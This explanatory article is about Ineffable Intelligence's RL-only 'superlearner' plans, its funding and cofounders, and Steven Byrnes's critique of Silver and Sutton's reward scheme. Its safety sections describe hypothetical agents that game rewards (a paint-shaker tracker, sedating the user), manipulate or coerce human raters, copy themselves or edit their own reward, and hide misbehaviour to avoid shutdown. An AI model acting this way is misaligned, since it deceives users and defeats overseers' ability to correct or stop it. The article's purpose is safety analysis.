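2. **Simulating the results.** The environment works out what each action leads to and returns a reward. Depending on the simulator, this may run on ordinary processors and not on GPUs.
3. **Learning.** Another group of chips uses the new experience to adjust the network.
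4. **Updating the copies.** The adjusted network goes back to all the copies, which then produce better experience.

A delay in any of these jobs can hold up the others. Suppose the network takes one millisecond to choose an action and the simulator takes nine to work out the result. A GPU serving one simulator would sit idle 90% of the time, but ten simulators taking turns could keep it busy. If updates travel slowly, the copies keep acting with an old version of the network, and the learner receives experience from that old version. This is why fast networking and close links between inference and training matter.

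The split of computing power between generating experience and training the network can also be very different. About 99% of AlphaZero's chips generated games, and the rest trained the network. Working out a new board position in Go takes very little computation. Simulating a detailed physical world would take far more, and Ineffable would have to pay for that on top of running the agent.

Ineffable differs less from other AI companies than its announcement implies. LLM developers now do a lot of RL too, and their models also have to generate answers, test them and learn from the results. The main difference is that Ineffable plans to use only RL. Without pretraining, its agent has to learn everything this way, including things an LLM learns easily from text.

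Google, Silver's former employer, is now both an investor in Ineffable and its supplier. It will earn money from the company's experiments even if they fail, and will own part of the company if they succeed. Nvidia is in a similar position, since it invested in the round and makes the chips. According to the Forbes report, big technology companies tend to care less about share prices than ordinary investors do, because their investments often come with chip or cloud deals. Google's and Nvidia's investments are therefore weaker evidence that they believe in Silver's method than the same amount from an investor with nothing to sell him.

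Ineffable takes some risk by relying on Google, whose own AI laboratory is a competitor. Google Cloud is only its "preferred" partner, which suggests that Ineffable can buy computing power elsewhere. The arrangement is not unusual. Thinking Machines, a new laboratory cofounded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has used Google's cloud since 2025 and expanded that use in April 2026, as Google Cloud (2026) announced.

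### The six cofounders

In September 2026, Kahn reported that six people had joined Silver with the title of cofounder. Four came from Google DeepMind.

| Cofounder | Earlier work | Job at Ineffable |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Apps | Managed large research projects at DeepMind, including AlphaStar; before that, technology programmes at Barclays and Deloitte | "Mission acceleration" |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | Studied groups of agents at DeepMind; worked on AlphaStar and on teams that played capture the flag in *Quake III Arena* | Runs the science team |
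| Lasse Espeholt | Helped build Google's MetNet weather models | Computing, infrastructure and engineering strategy |
| Heather Gorham | Partner at Flying Fish | Computing, fundraising and operations |
| Alexandre Laterre | Head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company that BioNTech bought in 2023 | Runs research engineering |
| Junhyuk Oh | Led RL on AlphaStar and later worked on learned RL algorithms | Runs RL |

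Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of the six founded the company. Companies House records support her, showing that Rose set up the company and Silver joined him as a director two months later. Startups sometimes give the title to important early employees, though, and some of the six may have arrived well before September. GeekWire reported in April that Gorham was on the "founding team", and she later helped secure the Google Cloud agreement. Still, it is odd that the man who registered the company is not called a cofounder when six people who joined later are. Ineffable seems to use "cofounder" for the people it expects to build the superlearner.

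Constantin also argues that Silver is rebuilding a DeepMind team from the years before Gemini took over, but only three of the six worked with him on AlphaStar. The other three have experience in weather models, research at a different company, and investment. AlphaStar is also a slightly awkward precedent for a company that rejects human data, because it began by imitating human players.

Czarnecki's background may be the best clue to the company's plan. In his work on capture the flag, agents cooperated with teammates and competed against other teams in a three-dimensional world. His appointment suggests that Ineffable might train agents against improving opponents, as in self-play, well beyond board games, although the company has not said so. Espeholt and Gorham both have computing in their job descriptions, which fits a plan that depends on generating large amounts of experience.

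### Ineffable among the new laboratories

Ineffable is one of several young companies, sometimes called "neolabs", founded by well-known researchers to pursue advanced AI. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion by January 2026 and had a reported valuation of up to $30 billion. Ineffable has raised a little over a third as much, at about a sixth of that valuation. Silver's rivals also include former colleagues. Kahn reports that some of those who worked with him on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero left to found Reflection AI, and that it too says it is pursuing superintelligence.

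Ineffable had no product when Constantin wrote on 7 September, and news coverage up to early December 2026 contains no sign of a product, revenue or further funding. Silver had no plans to release a product soon, so the lack of sales is weak evidence about the company's progress. That coverage also contains no research results from the company, though it could have published a technical paper that the press didn't report. A result from even a small simulated world would be more informative than early revenue, because it could show whether an agent that starts from nothing learns anything useful outside a game.

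## Safety: what has been said and what is disputed

Most public information about safety at Ineffable comes from Silver and his investors. Silver has endorsed a one-sentence 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

According to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026), Silver has pledged to give away everything he earns from his Ineffable shares. He made the pledge through Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, and it is the largest in the charity's history. At the April valuation, his stake of at most 65% would be worth up to about $3.3 billion. The pledge weakens one motive for cutting corners on safety, since he will not get rich from the shares. But he may still want to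 be first, and his investors still want a return. The pledge also does not cover his voting rights, so it does not limit his control of the company.

Index Ventures writes that it "pushed hard on governance, on culture, on David's long-term plans" before it invested, and that Silver's answers helped persuade it. It does not disclose what he agreed to, if anything. Answers given in conversation would not constrain the company the way an independent board or a right to halt training would. Sovereign AI announced the British government's investment without mentioning any safety conditions or any role for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

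Kahn doesn't describe any of the six cofounders' jobs as safety work. In November 2026 Fast AI Jobs listed three openings at the company, in research, platform and simulated universes. It put the headcount at 11 to 50, and in a company that small, researchers might work on safety without having it in their titles.

The investors' announcements and the press coverage have not revealed any safety policy, safety team, outside testing or binding governance terms. Ineffable may have some of these without having publicized them.

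### A reward that users can correct

The 2025 essay gives the best available idea of how Silver might control a superlearner. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent maximizing a single fixed signal, such as profit, would not reliably do what its users want. They suggest a reward function that is itself a neural network, with learning on two levels:

1. **The agent pursues measurable signals.** The network takes in the user's request and what is happening in the environment, and outputs a reward. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results.
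2. **The user corrects the reward.** The user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network to choose or combine the signals better.

In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Each s is a signal and each w is its weight. The agent changes its behaviour to increase R, while the outer level changes the weights to increase the user's satisfaction with that behaviour. The outer level needs little human data. A user might give one rating a week, while a fitness tracker produces readings all day.

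The essay gives no numbers for its fitness example, but suppose the agent earns one point per 1,000 steps, one per hour of sleep, and one for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate is below 80. The agent soon finds that it can raise the step count by getting the tracker attached to a paint shaker. When the user discovers this and complains, the network cuts the reward for steps to 0.2 points per 1,000.

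| What the agent brings about | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Score at first | Score after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,000 | 6 | 72 | 19 | 15 |
| Three months of real exercise | 9,000 | 7.5 | 66 | 30.5 | 23.3 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 40,000 | 6 | 72 | 54 | 22 |
| Sedatives and beta blockers | 5,000 | 10 | 57 | 38 | 34 |

After the correction, real exercise scores higher than the paint shaker. But drugs score higher than both, because sedatives lengthen sleep and beta blockers slow the heart without making anyone fitter. The user could complain again, and the designers could add a signal that is harder to fake, such as the user's mile time. Repeated corrections like these will eventually produce a good coach if the agent runs out of tricks before it finds one that the user doesn't notice or can't undo. The agent might also influence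 the ratings, perhaps by flattering the user, and then the outer level would adjust the weights in the wrong direction.

Ineffable has not said whether it will use this scheme. It would be hard to use early in training, because the reward network has to interpret goals like "improve my fitness". The agents in the essay could rely on an LLM for that, but a superlearner that starts without language could not, so the company would have to choose the first rewards another way.

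### The risks that Silver and Sutton acknowledge

Silver and Sutton write that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks". An agent that pursues a long-term goal on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene. AI that moves away from human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. If Ineffable uses learned update rules like DiscoRL, people may struggle to understand both how its agent learns and how it thinks.

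The essay also lists some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward by trial and error. In the thought experiment where an AI told to make paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources, Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could change the AI's reward before that happens. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set each other, and add that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Finally, experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow AI self-improvement.

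That last benefit may not apply to Ineffable, because a simulated world can run as fast as the computers allow. The first benefit, adaptability, also carries a risk. One of the essay's examples is an agent that learns to get around malfunctioning hardware, and the same agent might learn to get around an attempt to switch it off.

### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on making RL agents safe, replied to the essay in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AI will be RL agents, not LLMs. But he argues that nobody knows how to make such an agent care about people or reliably follow their instructions, and that the essay's proposal would not solve this problem.

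Part of Byrnes's case is specification gaming, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. The paint shaker is another of his examples, and he expects worse from more capable agents. An agent with five years to raise a user's Spanish score could bribe or threaten the examiner, or steal money to pay for tutors and research. If the reward includes human feedback, the agent could manipulate that too, by forcing people to give good ratings.

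Even a perfect reward function would not rule out goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. An agent comparing plans has to rely on its value function, because the actual reward arrives only after it acts. The agent learns this function from past experience, so it may be badly wrong about a plan unlike any the agent has tried. The reward usually corrects the error afterward, but the correction comes too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function.

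Byrnes finds the clearest examples in people. Many people refuse an addictive drug that their brains would find rewarding, because they do not want to become addicts. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer would be less happy if an agent edited the reward function the programmer had written.

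A superlearner might be less prone to goal misgeneralization than most agents, because it would never stop learning and new situations would soon become familiar. Irreversible actions would still be dangerous, and so would anything the agent deliberately avoided trying.

### Why trial and error might stop working

RL researchers already deal with both kinds of fault. They train an agent and watch what it does, and if it misbehaves they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for quite a while, with impressive demonstrations and growing profits. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off for misbehaving could hide the misbehaviour until they can no longer stop it.

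The main disagreement with the essay is over its reliance on people correcting rewards by trial and error. Both sides agree that this works on weak agents. In the fitness example, the correction depends on the user finding the paint shaker, which a strong enough agent would prevent.

An agent could deceive its programmers only if it knew they existed and could affect them. AlphaGo Zero could only place stones on a board. A superlearner confined to a simulation might be equally harmless for a time, but it will have to communicate with people to give them new science and technology. By then, having trained it in isolation may offer little protection. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, explains how even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans little chance of controlling it.

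### An agent with no human habits

Byrnes also argues that an RL agent would not pick up human decency from watching people. In pretraining, an LLM learns to reproduce what it observes, so if the next letter in a text is "a", it learns to output "a". An RL agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but it does not acquire any wish to queue or to respect the queue. Byrnes attributes most people's inclination to follow norms and care about others to innate social drives, which are part of the brain's reward function. An LLM gets a version of this behaviour by imitating human writing. An RL agent would have neither the social drives nor the imitation, so he expects it to be indifferent to people by default and to act kindly only when that serves its goals.

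The argument applies more strongly to Ineffable than to the essay it was aimed at, because the superlearner that Huang and Lin describe could not start with human data, as Silver and Sutton's agents could. Byrnes is fairly relaxed about the apparent kindness of LLMs because they learn from human data, which Ineffable would be removing.

One possible answer is that agents could learn to cooperate by living together, as Czarnecki's teams of agents did in capture the flag. Byrnes rejects this. He says that if an agent benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations, it can learn to cooperate in those and still betray its partners in the other 5%. His reasoning seems right, but nobody has built an agent of this kind that is capable enough to test it. He bases his confidence that such an agent would be callous on argument and an analogy to human sociopaths.

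### Does the second level help?

Byrnes anticipates the objection that he has ignored the essay's outer level, where feedback changes the reward. He finds the description of this level vague. His best guess is that a small RL system inside the reward function learns from two buttons, "good" and "bad", how to weight, say, 100 signals, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He calls the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing the weights is no help if every possible set would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

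The conclusion depends on every set of weights being dangerous, which he supports with examples but does not prove. That claim is plausible for an agent that can bribe, threaten and drug people. A weaker agent has fewer options, so some sets of weights may be safe for it. The two-level scheme could therefore work well in a product but fail in a superintelligence.

Silver and Sutton also mention in a footnote that the user's feedback could be the agent's real objective, with the other signals serving only as a means to it. That would avoid the problems of having a fixed set of signals as the final goal. Byrnes replies that the agent would then gain by coercing or altering the user.

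Byrnes considers other remedies, including rewards that cover only the near future, such as fitness over the next hour. This corresponds to a low γ, the discount factor for later rewards. If γ were 0.5 per day, a point ten days away would be worth about a thousandth of a point today, and a five-year scheme to corrupt a Spanish exam would not be worth starting. But the agent would also lose the ability to make good long-term plans, one of the main attractions of the era of experience. Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have studied MONA, a method that aims to stop agents from carrying out long-term strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes considers it too limiting, and agrees with Silver and Sutton that advanced AI will probably need long-term goals.

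He thinks a safe reward function probably exists and is trying to find one by studying human social instincts. He asks Silver to publish a proposed reward function in pseudocode so others can look for ways to game it.

### Replies to Byrnes

Silver does not appear to have replied in public. He had already said on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks Byrnes quotes, that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers" and that making such systems safe would take "an enormous amount of research". He also suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being might be safer than today's AI, because it would adapt when people showed distress. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write that goal as a reward function.

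Sutton did reply, on X. In a talk that Byrnes discusses, Sutton questioned the fear, saying that the AIs "don't even exist yet" and suggesting that people assume the worst about an unfamiliar "other". This argument is weak coming from Sutton, who co-wrote the essay, because the essay makes detailed predictions about AIs that don't exist yet. Anyone who can predict those AIs' abilities from their algorithms can also predict something about their goals.

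A more promising reply came from a commenter on Byrnes's post, who was inclined to think that developers will have to solve reward hacking (also called specification gaming) before AI can become extremely capable. An agent that fakes its test results does not learn to write good software, so companies have a commercial reason to stop it. The tools they develop could then help with safety too, though the commenter conceded that goal misgeneralization might remain. Byrnes answered that he expects companies to fix the obvious lying and cheating with existing methods, but that this is little evidence about agents that can foresee the fixes.

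According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AIs will work out the solution themselves.

### How far evidence from LLMs carries over

The commenter's evidence came from two 2025 LLMs, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Even if later models rarely cheated, that would not settle the argument with Byrnes. It would fit the commenter's view, but also Byrnes's, because he expects cheating to look solved before it becomes dangerous.

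A superlearner might also be harder to monitor. LLMs often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of deception. They reason in readable language because they learned from human text, and nothing would lead a superlearner to do the same unless its training rewarded it. Its developers would have to judge it by its actions or find ways to interpret its network.

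In other respects, it is hard to know how far findings about LLMs apply to a superlearner. Byrnes saw early signs in 2025 that RL was making LLMs behave worse, and a superlearner would learn by RL alone. But LLMs are first trained on human text, so their developers can tell them in plain English not to cheat. A new superlearner would not understand that instruction. It also would not know what a programmer or a safety test was, so at first it would be much less able to deceive anyone than an LLM that has read about both.
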